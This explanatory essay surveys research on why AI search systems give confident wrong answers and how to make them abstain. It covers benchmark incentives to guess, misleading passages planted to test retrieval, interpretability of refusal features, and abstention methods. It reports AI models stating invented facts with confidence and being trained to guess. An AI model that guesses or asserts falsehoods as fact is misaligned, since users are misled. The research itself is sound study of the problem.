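If two sources conflict, an obvious remedy is to look for a third. How much the third source adds depends on where its author got the information. Suppose that the Harnby museum opened in either 1947 or 1974, that both years seem equally likely at first, and that a writer who looks up the date gets it right 70% of the time. One page that gives 1947 makes the odds in favour of that year

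0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 to 1,

which is a probability of 70%. If three writers looked up the date separately and all found 1947, the odds would multiply:

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. But if two of them copied the first, their pages would add nothing and the probability would stay at 70%. A system that simply counted pages would be 93% confident in both cases.

Models can distinguish repeated evidence from separate evidence when they are told where each report came from. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B's choice moved by only 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same evidence as the first. It moved by a further 58.7 points when the second speaker had separate evidence. This additional shift was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 points for GPT-6 Sol.

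Web pages rarely show that a claim was copied, and without that information, repetition can be persuasive. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. This would help explain why the false "Perspectives" update lasted after many sites had copied it. With additional training, the team reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

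### Collections polluted by AI-written text

AI makes it easy to copy other pages, but the copies don't necessarily make answers wrong. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 search questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. They then added up to 20 AI-written articles per question, one at a time, until two-thirds of each collection was AI-written. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, wrote the articles by combining the Google results, as a content farm might.

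By the end of the experiment, AI-written articles filled about 80% of the top ten results. With BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7%. When a language model ranked the pages, accuracy rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.2%. The correct answer appeared in 66.8% of the AI-written articles, compared with 51.7% of the original Google results.

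Yu and colleagues reasonably argue that stable accuracy hides a loss of variety. If most of the results are based on the same ten pages, a mistake in one of those pages can reappear in many articles that look independent. The experiment didn't measure how often this happened.

A second version of the experiment used misleading articles, in which a model had replaced names and numbers with plausible alternatives. BM25 ranked some of these in the top ten, where they made up 24% of results at the halfway point and 19% at the end. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only to 65.6%. When a language model did the ranking, almost none of them reached the top ten.

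This is reassuring for well-covered subjects, but it is limited evidence about data voids. Every question kept its ten original pages, so the false articles were never the only sources, unlike in the hot dog hoax.

A model may also give too much weight to text it wrote itself. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a single retrieved article that the answering system had written had a disproportionate influence on its response. If this happens in real products, a few AI-written pages could affect answers long before such pages make up most of the search results.

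### How much error good sources remove

Pham and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether poor web content causes the errors. They removed the misleading pages and gave models only documents that supported the correct answer. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Correct with search | Correct with only good documents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
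| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| o3-mini | 12.2% | 56.7% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.9% | 33.5% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.4% | 49.2% | 40% |

(The search scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 differ slightly from those in the team's main results.)

Better sources removed between about a third and half of the failures. Some of the remaining failures reflect the difficulty of the questions, which often require counting, reading a chart or telling similar events apart. Even the human researchers averaged only 50.4% when given a short list of pages that included the right one. Newer models would probably do better with the good documents, and some of the remaining failures may have been abstentions. The percentages therefore can't be applied to ordinary searches, but they suggest that giving a generator good pages doesn't ensure good answers.

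On easier questions, sources can account for nearly all the errors. In the SMeL Test, adding one encyclopedia article removed almost all of o3's failures. This is the strongest laboratory support for the providers' explanation, and it fits Margaret Sullivan's case, where her correction fixed the overview about the inauguration. In *DRNOISE*, though, one bad document overrode good sources that were present throughout. Publishing better pages would help most where the bad ones are easy to recognise.

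The models could have avoided their errors without a better page, even where one would have fixed the answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman allowed them to abstain, and the models could rank the sources correctly when asked.

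## Why guessing is the default: scoring theory and evidence from inside models

OpenAI's o3 could tell fan fiction from an encyclopedia, yet it almost never declined to answer when it had only the fan fiction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such behaviour that doesn't depend on the web. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that the first stage of training produces false statements even when the training text is accurate, and that later training and the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

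In their simplest example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors from accurate training text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters so that its probabilities fit a huge body of text as closely as possible. Suppose the text is accurate but never gives a certain woman's birthday. When a sentence begins "Her birthday is", the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities represent the uncertainty correctly. But the software then picks one date, and the finished sentence states it as fact, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

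To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging one. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

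where |V| is the number of valid responses. For the unknown birthday, judging is little better than tossing a coin, so its error rate is close to 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. Unless δ is large, the model will be wrong about 99% of the time.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output gets a probability above the threshold with how often the training text does. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training text is nothing like that. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Pretraining therefore works against a model abstaining more often than its training text does.

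The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how common such gaps are. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates how much a sample has missed. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the next fact is quite likely to be new. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could remember every fact it saw once and still make this many errors on facts it never saw.

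Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and town meeting notes as likely places for one-off facts. The closing date of the Harnby ferry would be that kind of fact. National capitals appear so often that the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem covers a simplified case where each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Real facts follow patterns, such as ferries often closing when bridges open. These patterns improve a model's guesses but also make the wrong ones more plausible. The theorem also applies only to pretrained models, before developers train them to behave as assistants.

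### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

That later training does reduce false statements, so Kalai and colleagues need another argument to explain why so many remain. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, and a blank is worth zero, so guessing beats abstaining however unsure the student is. The proof is short and applies to any model.

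The 2025 paper examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. Pham and colleagues' SealQA scores and NewsGuard's fail rate also count an abstention as a failure.

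Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi used to test AI Overviews, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy score is slightly lower.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second incentive to guess. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings which answers people prefer. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model scores the confident ones higher. This training would encourage guessing even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

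### When an answer is worth the risk

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is greater than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t.

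With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) If the Harnby passages gave the model a 50% chance of guessing the right year, the expected score for answering would be

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1,

so it should abstain. If wrong answers cost nothing, the same guess would be worth +0.5 and the model should answer.

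The rule also works for vaguer answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that it has at least t confidence in, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The Harnby model might have only 50% confidence in 1962 but 90% confidence that the ferry stopped within 20 years of the bridge opening. At t = 0.75, it could give the 20-year range instead of the year.

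Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. A classifier with a "reject option" can refuse to classify a difficult case, such as a smudged letter, instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The classifier should therefore reject whenever 1 − p is greater than d. With d = 1 − t, this is the same threshold rule. Setting t at 0.75 means treating a rejection as a quarter as bad as an error.

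Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the model's estimates are reasonably accurate, raises selective accuracy. Suppose a system receives 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of the remaining 30. Suppose also that its estimates match these chances.

| Threshold | Coverage | Correct answers | Selective accuracy | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
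|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 62 | 62% | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 56 | 80% | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 38 | 95% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The best threshold depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, the system should answer everything, as accuracy-based leaderboards encourage. But the threshold only helps if the system's estimates are accurate. If it estimated a 95% chance of being right on each of the 100 questions, it would answer them all even with a 3-point penalty per error, and score −52.

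### What search changes

Search can raise a model's chance of being right, but it doesn't change how the test scores a guess. Kalai and colleagues note that their proof about guessing covers models with RAG, so a guess still scores higher than a blank answer when the search fails. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% however good search becomes, because some questions have no available answer. A data void is one example, at least until someone publishes the missing fact.

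Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment suggests how large the incentive to guess is. Under its strict marking, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 45% of the time and wrong about 47% after a failed search. On 100 questions, it would finish 45 points ahead of a model that always abstained if errors carried no penalty. It would finish 2 points behind if each error lost 1 point, and 96 points behind if each lost 3. A model trained to maximise accuracy would answer anyway, but the experiment didn't examine how Anthropic trained Claude.

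Retrieval may also distort the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose the model's best guess for the year the ferry stopped is the year the Harnby bridge opened. This guess has a 20% chance of being right, and the model also estimates 20%, so at t = 0.75 it abstains. Then it reads three pages about Harnby, none of which gives the ferry's last year, and its estimate rises to 80%. It now answers, but the true chance is still 20%, so its expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. A penalty for errors can't prevent this, because the model is applying the rule correctly to a wrong estimate.

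This last step is still a conjecture. It fits Joren and colleagues' finding that models declined to answer less often when given passages, but that finding could have other explanations. A direct test would be to record the model's estimate before and after adding a page that is on topic but doesn't help answer the question, then compare both estimates with how often the model is right.

### A refusal that a familiar name can suppress

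In 2025 Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, to find what determines whether it answers a question or declines. It identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which ones led to the first word of a reply.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. A group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted replies like the first. These features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked a question. Other features, which respond to familiar people and subjects, suppressed them when the question named Jordan but not when it named Batkin.

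The team tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

A mistake about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows how the mechanism can fail. When asked to name one of his papers, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. Weakening these features enough made the model decline to answer. When the team asked the same question about a less famous researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

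These experiments cover one model and a few prompts. The researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to see an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Research on another model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, offers some support. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma and showed that altering them changed its behaviour, but tested them only in English. The post describes tests in Arabic, in which the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Altering the features still had an effect in those tests, so the mechanism can operate on a "known" fact that is false.

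The findings fit the theory about pretraining well. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", a guess of the kind pretraining encourages. But the findings complicate the argument that later training rewards guessing, because later training taught this model to decline by default. The model's weakness seems to be that a familiar name can override the refusal, even when the model has no evidence for the specific answer.

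This could matter a lot for search, since retrieved pages usually repeat the name in the question. Three pages about Harnby might make the village familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even if none of them gives the date. Anthropic's questions came without retrieved pages, so this is also a conjecture.

### Internal signs that an answer will be wrong

A model could use the threshold rule only if it had some estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers look for such an estimate in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from those numbers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which hidden states revealed a model's errors or helped detect false statements as the model wrote them. Some systems already use hidden states to decide whether to call an outside tool.

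*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, using the hidden states from the question and the first 48 tokens of the response. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen wrong one. A probe that used only surface features of the text scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and one that used the words themselves scored 0.641. The hidden states therefore seem to contain extra information, but only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong. The paper also warns that the hidden states do not outperform every method of reading the visible text.

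*What Am I Missing?* (2026) tested probes on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which could ask a "teacher" questions before answering. Even without the teacher's reply, the probe's predictions of whether the model was right had a Brier score of 0.157 for the smallest model and 0.121 for a larger one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the result, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. If a model were right 85% of the time, always predicting 85% would score about 0.128, so these scores mean little unless we know how often each model was right.

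These probes all look for signs that an answer is correct, not signs that the retrieved pages support it. A search product would need both signals to tell whether it was repeating a weak page, relying on memory or guessing.

The best evidence that models can judge whether they have enough context to answer a question comes from their behaviour. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given special instructions, could reliably rate whether context was sufficient. Yet it often gave wrong answers when its own context was insufficient, so while answering, it either didn't make that judgement or didn't act on it.

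### Do models know how likely they are to be right?

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four models could adjust to a stated penalty. They asked each model the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Coverage and selective accuracy in this table are calculated from the published scores.

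| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Coverage with check | Selective accuracy with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

The check made every model more reliable, so a model's two answers together contain information about how likely it is to be right that it doesn't use when it answers once. But the models also withheld some correct answers, so their accuracy over all questions fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, which would lower their scores on a leaderboard even though they had become more reliable.

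The team then stated the scoring rule in each question. With a 1-point penalty for errors, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a 3-point penalty, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining every time and means that fewer than 75% of their answers were correct. So the models' confidence partly tracks their accuracy but is too high.

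Later training may make those estimates worse. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper he co-wrote, Vempala (2025) says that post-training destroys calibration. According to the *Nature* paper, a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated. The two statements are compatible. In the theorem's sense, a calibrated model writes guesses about as often as the training text states facts, which a good assistant should stop doing. The assistant can still keep an accurate internal estimate of its chances of being correct, as the threshold rule requires.

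### Does benchmark scoring drive training?

This is the weakest part of the argument. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment, but it tests finished models. It shows that a method for reducing errors lowers accuracy scores, and that stating a penalty for errors removes this disadvantage. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the models to guess. To show that, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, select one by accuracy and the other by a score that penalises errors, and compare how often they abstain.

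Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods as well as to advertise the result. This is plausible, but the companies also set their own training rewards. OpenAI could penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for any leaderboard to change, though its published accuracy would be lower. Developers also seem to have a good deal of freedom over how often their models decline to answer. In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%, though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks.

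Stating the penalty in each question also has a practical problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a search engine how sure it should be before it answers, so the provider would have to choose a threshold for them. The right threshold depends on the question, because an invented weight limit for a lift could injure someone, while an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm.

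## Making a system abstain without retraining it

A provider can apply its chosen threshold without changing the model, even though the model tends to answer anyway. It can use software to decide whether to answer before the model writes anything, or instruct the model when to decline. It can also separately estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and check the draft against the source pages. As a last resort, it can withhold the finished answer.

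### Deciding before the model writes

Every search system already scores pages to rank them, so the easiest rule to add is to decline when even the top page scores badly. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports that this rule can make accuracy worse. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B the top five documents for questions from BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that take some reasoning, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. With one retriever, the system got about 65% right when it answered every question, but only 39.1% when it answered just the 10% with the highest top scores. Choosing 10% of the questions by the spread of scores among the first 25 results instead raised accuracy to 76.8%.

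That was the most extreme case. With BM25, the word-matching formula, neither signal predicted correct answers much better than chance. A high score mostly means that a page resembles the question, as all three Harnby pages would.

A more useful test is whether the context is sufficient to answer the query. A rater model can label this, and the system can refuse every query whose context is labeled insufficient. Suppose the system receives 100 queries. The context is sufficient for 70, and the model answers 63 of those correctly. The context is insufficient for the other 30, and the model answers 9 of those correctly. If the system answers every query, it gets 72 out of 100 right. If it refuses the 30 with insufficient context, it gets 63 out of 70 right, or 90%, but it loses 9 correct answers while avoiding 21 wrong ones.

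If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, refusing pays only when

21c > 9, or c > 9/21 ≈ 0.43.

The break-even penalty for a wrong answer rises quickly as the model's guesses improve. Joren and colleagues found 35% to 62% accuracy with insufficient context. For a blanket refusal to score better, the penalty would have to be at least 0.54 points at 35% accuracy and 1.63 points at 62%. They call the rule "heavy-handed" for this reason.

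A system can also use a router, a component that decides whether the model should answer before any response is generated. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested one with twelve models. Keeping only the 80% of cases in which the router was most confident gave an average accuracy of 88.8% and a false answer rate of 4.6%. Keeping only the most confident 50% raised accuracy to 94.3% and lowered the false answer rate to 1.3%. Accuracy at the 50% level varied by model, from 83.3% for one with 90 million parameters to 99.4% for one with 27 billion.

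A system that finds its evidence insufficient may search again instead of declining, which can undo the benefit of checking. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about additions that the wiki documented later.

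Thakur and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. In 38 of them, a single search that returned five passages led to more correct abstentions than no search. This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues' finding that models decline less often with passages, but their figures also included questions that the passages could answer. Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that nothing in the wiki copy answered.

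In another version, the model assessed its retrieved passages and could request up to two more searches. Correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Returning ten passages instead of five also reduced abstention. For questions like these, a provider could get more abstentions with almost no loss of accuracy by searching only once.

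Thakur and colleagues also distinguish abstention from premise denial, a similar-looking reply that claims something doesn't exist when the search only failed to find it. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki copy predated the item. Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B denied the premise, replying that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. The overview's claim that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction was a similar mistake. A provider that counted such replies as abstentions would overestimate how cautious its system is.

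### Telling the model when to decline

An instruction is the easiest thing to change. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how well instructions work in three small models: Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question appeared with up to four sets of five passages:

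- **Supportive:** all five passages came from pages that held the answer.
- **Degraded:** three came from those pages, and two were related but useless.
- **Missing:** all five were related but useless.
- **Misleading:** four were useless, and the fifth was a real passage edited to support a wrong answer.

Setiawan made one passage misleading by changing the name of a song's performer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The right response to missing or misleading evidence was to abstain.

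Setiawan compared five policies. The first told the model to answer from the passages and gave no advice about abstaining. The second added a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. The third told the model to reason about this step by step before deciding.

Under the last two policies, the model answered the question again from memory. In the fourth, the system abstained if the two answers differed. In the fifth, a separate program checked each passage against the answer from memory, and the system abstained if any passage contradicted that answer. Under both policies, if the model had no confident answer from memory, the system kept the answer from the passages.

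The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly under the second policy when it had supportive evidence.

| Policy | Answered with misleading evidence | Answered with supportive evidence | Declined with degraded evidence, though able to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if information is missing | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
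| Reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Compare with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Check passages against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The simple rule worked when evidence was missing. Under the second policy, no model answered more than 1% of those questions. Most models rarely answered them even without the rule, perhaps because every response had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain". If that field made the difference, a provider could easily add one.

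The same rule failed on misleading evidence. Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions. Across all three models, 63% of the answers given under this rule repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. The instruction told the model to check whether the passages contained enough information, and they did, but the information was false, like the day-trip website's date for the Harnby museum. Longer reasoning about whether the passages contained enough information helped little.

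The models did better on HotpotQA, where an answer has to fit facts from several passages. Setiawan suggests that a false name often breaks the link between those facts. Most questions about an obscure village or company don't involve such a link.

Comparing answers with the model's memory cut the number of misleading questions it answered by about two-thirds, but also discarded many good answers. The method depends on the model already knowing something about the subject. On HotpotQA, Phi had no answer from memory for 95% of questions, so the comparison hardly changed its behaviour. In a data void, the model would usually have nothing to compare the false page with, so the method wouldn't catch it.

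These results may not carry over to the large models in search products, because Setiawan tested compressed copies of small models and included only questions whose answers could be swapped cleanly. But using a larger model probably doesn't solve the problem by itself, since o3 was given similar instructions in the SMeL Test and still answered from fan fiction.

Stricter wording can make models abstain too often. When Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from another benchmark that allowed answers only from the retrieved passages, the models declined many of the answerable Minecraft questions.

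### Combining the sufficiency label with confidence

Instead of a blanket refusal, Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which uses two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. For open models such as Gemma, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether the answer was right. This was too expensive for the commercial models, so they asked each one for its two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and used the higher probability. A smaller model supplied the sufficiency label.

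Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then combines the signals:

chance of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × label + c × confidence)),

where the label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. The system declines when the predicted chance of a wrong answer is too high, and the provider can move that limit to get more coverage or more accuracy.

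The invented 100 queries show why two signals help. Suppose that the model's confidence splits them like this:

| Context | Confidence | Queries | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High | 55 | 53 | 96% |
| Sufficient | Low | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Insufficient | High | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Insufficient | Low | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A blanket refusal of insufficient context throws away the third group, which is worth more than the second. The system could instead refuse only the last group:

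| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 72% | 44 | −12 |
| Refuse if context is insufficient | 70% | 90% | 56 | 42 |
| Refuse only if both signals are bad | 80% | 87.5% | 60 | 40 |
| Answer only if both signals are good | 55% | 96% | 51 | 47 |

Refusing only when both signals are bad loses 2 correct answers and avoids 18 wrong ones, so it raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.11 points. When the penalty is 3 points, the strictest rule scores highest.

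On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5% at around 70% coverage. Gemma 27B gained over 10%, but only at the strictest settings. These gains are compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage, so they measure only what the label adds, not the full benefit of abstaining.

On MuSiQue, the label added nothing for Gemma, so the fitted formula gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence already predicted most of the errors. The labeling method may also have contributed. The smaller model read the passages in pieces and labeled them sufficient only if one piece was sufficient alone, so it could wrongly label them insufficient when the answer needed facts from two pieces.

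Neither signal measures whether a source is reliable, so the day-trip website's wrong date could pass on both.

### Confidence when the system searches in steps

Many newer systems search, reason about the results, and search again before they answer. A poor first query can make every later step go wrong, and a confidence score based only on the final answer may miss this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) tests this whole process with a method called R2C.

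The system first answers normally. R2C then reruns it several times, usually from a randomly chosen step, making one of three changes each time. It may reword the search query, tell the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search differently, or have the model check the finished answer against a summary of the documents and search again if the answer fails. Confidence is the share of reruns that reach the original answer. For example, if the first run said the Harnby ferry stopped running in 1962 and only four of ten reruns agreed, confidence would be 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would decline to answer.

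Soudani and colleagues tried R2C on five such systems, mostly built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the next best method. Several methods based on the probabilities of individual words scored near 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

In the abstention test, R2C made the right choice on 80.3% of questions on average, compared with 75.4% for the best rival. A right choice means answering when the answer is correct and declining when it would have been wrong. Because these systems got most of the questions wrong, though, a system that always declined would also have scored well. The middle column of this table is calculated from their published accuracy, averaged over the five systems.

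| Questions | Right choices if the system always declined | Right choices with R2C |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| MuSiQue | 87.2% | 87.4% |

R2C was clearly useful on the two easier sets. On MuSiQue, where the systems rarely answered correctly, it did no better than declining everything.

The extra runs cost money, but a few may be enough. With three reruns, R2C reached about the same AUROC as the closest competing methods did with ten, while generating about 700 tokens instead of 1,700. The reruns are independent, so a system can run them in parallel to limit the delay.

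Soudani and colleagues tested R2C only on questions with short answers and leave longer answers to later work. R2C can detect an answer that depends on which pages a search happens to find, but it misses a mistake that every search finds. Agreement among web pages has the same weakness. If every reworded search leads back to the same false page, all ten reruns will agree on 1947 for the Harnby museum.

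### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A threshold of 0.9 sounds strict, but the number doesn't say how often the system will be wrong. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The provider runs the system on calibration questions with known answers, records how errors change as the threshold rises, and picks a value with a small allowance for the limited sample. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies one version to models that reason step by step. It ensures that

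probability(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α,

where α might be 5%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same mixture. A provider that calibrated on popular searches couldn't rely on the guarantee for questions about ferries in small villages.

The limit is also an average over all questions. If 90% of queries were common and had a 1% error rate, the other 10%, where evidence is thin and abstention matters most, could have a 41% error rate and the total would still be 5%. *Pause and Reflect* also points out that a system that always abstained would satisfy the guarantee, because it would never be confidently wrong.

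Retrieval also makes calibration harder to rely on. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide which retrieved passages to trust. A correct passage should score above the threshold with probability 1 − α, provided that at least one correct passage exists for each question. Real systems also use only the top few results, and if the correct passage isn't among them, the calibration no longer matches the new question. In a data void, no correct passage exists, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Every passage above the threshold could then be wrong, and the method wouldn't detect it.

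### Checking the draft

Once the model has written a draft, a checker can look at a specific claim instead of predicting whether some answer will be right. *SURE-RAG* (2026) labels a draft supported if the passages back its central claims, refuted if they contradict at least one, and insufficient otherwise. Only supported drafts count as safe to show, and a threshold on the checker's score controls how many the system releases.

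If the draft said that the Harnby ferry stopped in 1962, this check should label it insufficient, because the passages give that year only for the bridge. Passages would also fail if they covered one step of the reasoning but not the next, or if two pages had an unresolved conflict. But the draft that dates the museum to 1947 would pass, because a page supports that date.

Checking a draft claim by claim could let a system give a partial answer instead of rejecting the whole draft over one bad sentence. It could delete the ferry's closing date, for example, and keep the statement that the ferry took only foot passengers. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested this approach with a conformal threshold in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

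Their system searches up to three times, writes an answer, and splits it into single claims. Each claim c receives a score for the question x:

R(c) = the highest value of similarity(x, d) × similarity(c, d) over all retrieved documents d,

with negative values set to zero. A claim scores well if some document resembles both the question and the claim. The system deletes every claim below the threshold.

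Rehman and Yeh set the threshold using calibration answers whose claims a language model has labeled as supported or not. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims. They sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and, in the standard conformal method, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration questions and 1 − α is the target. With 30 questions and a 95% target, 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the highest of the 30 thresholds is used for every new answer.

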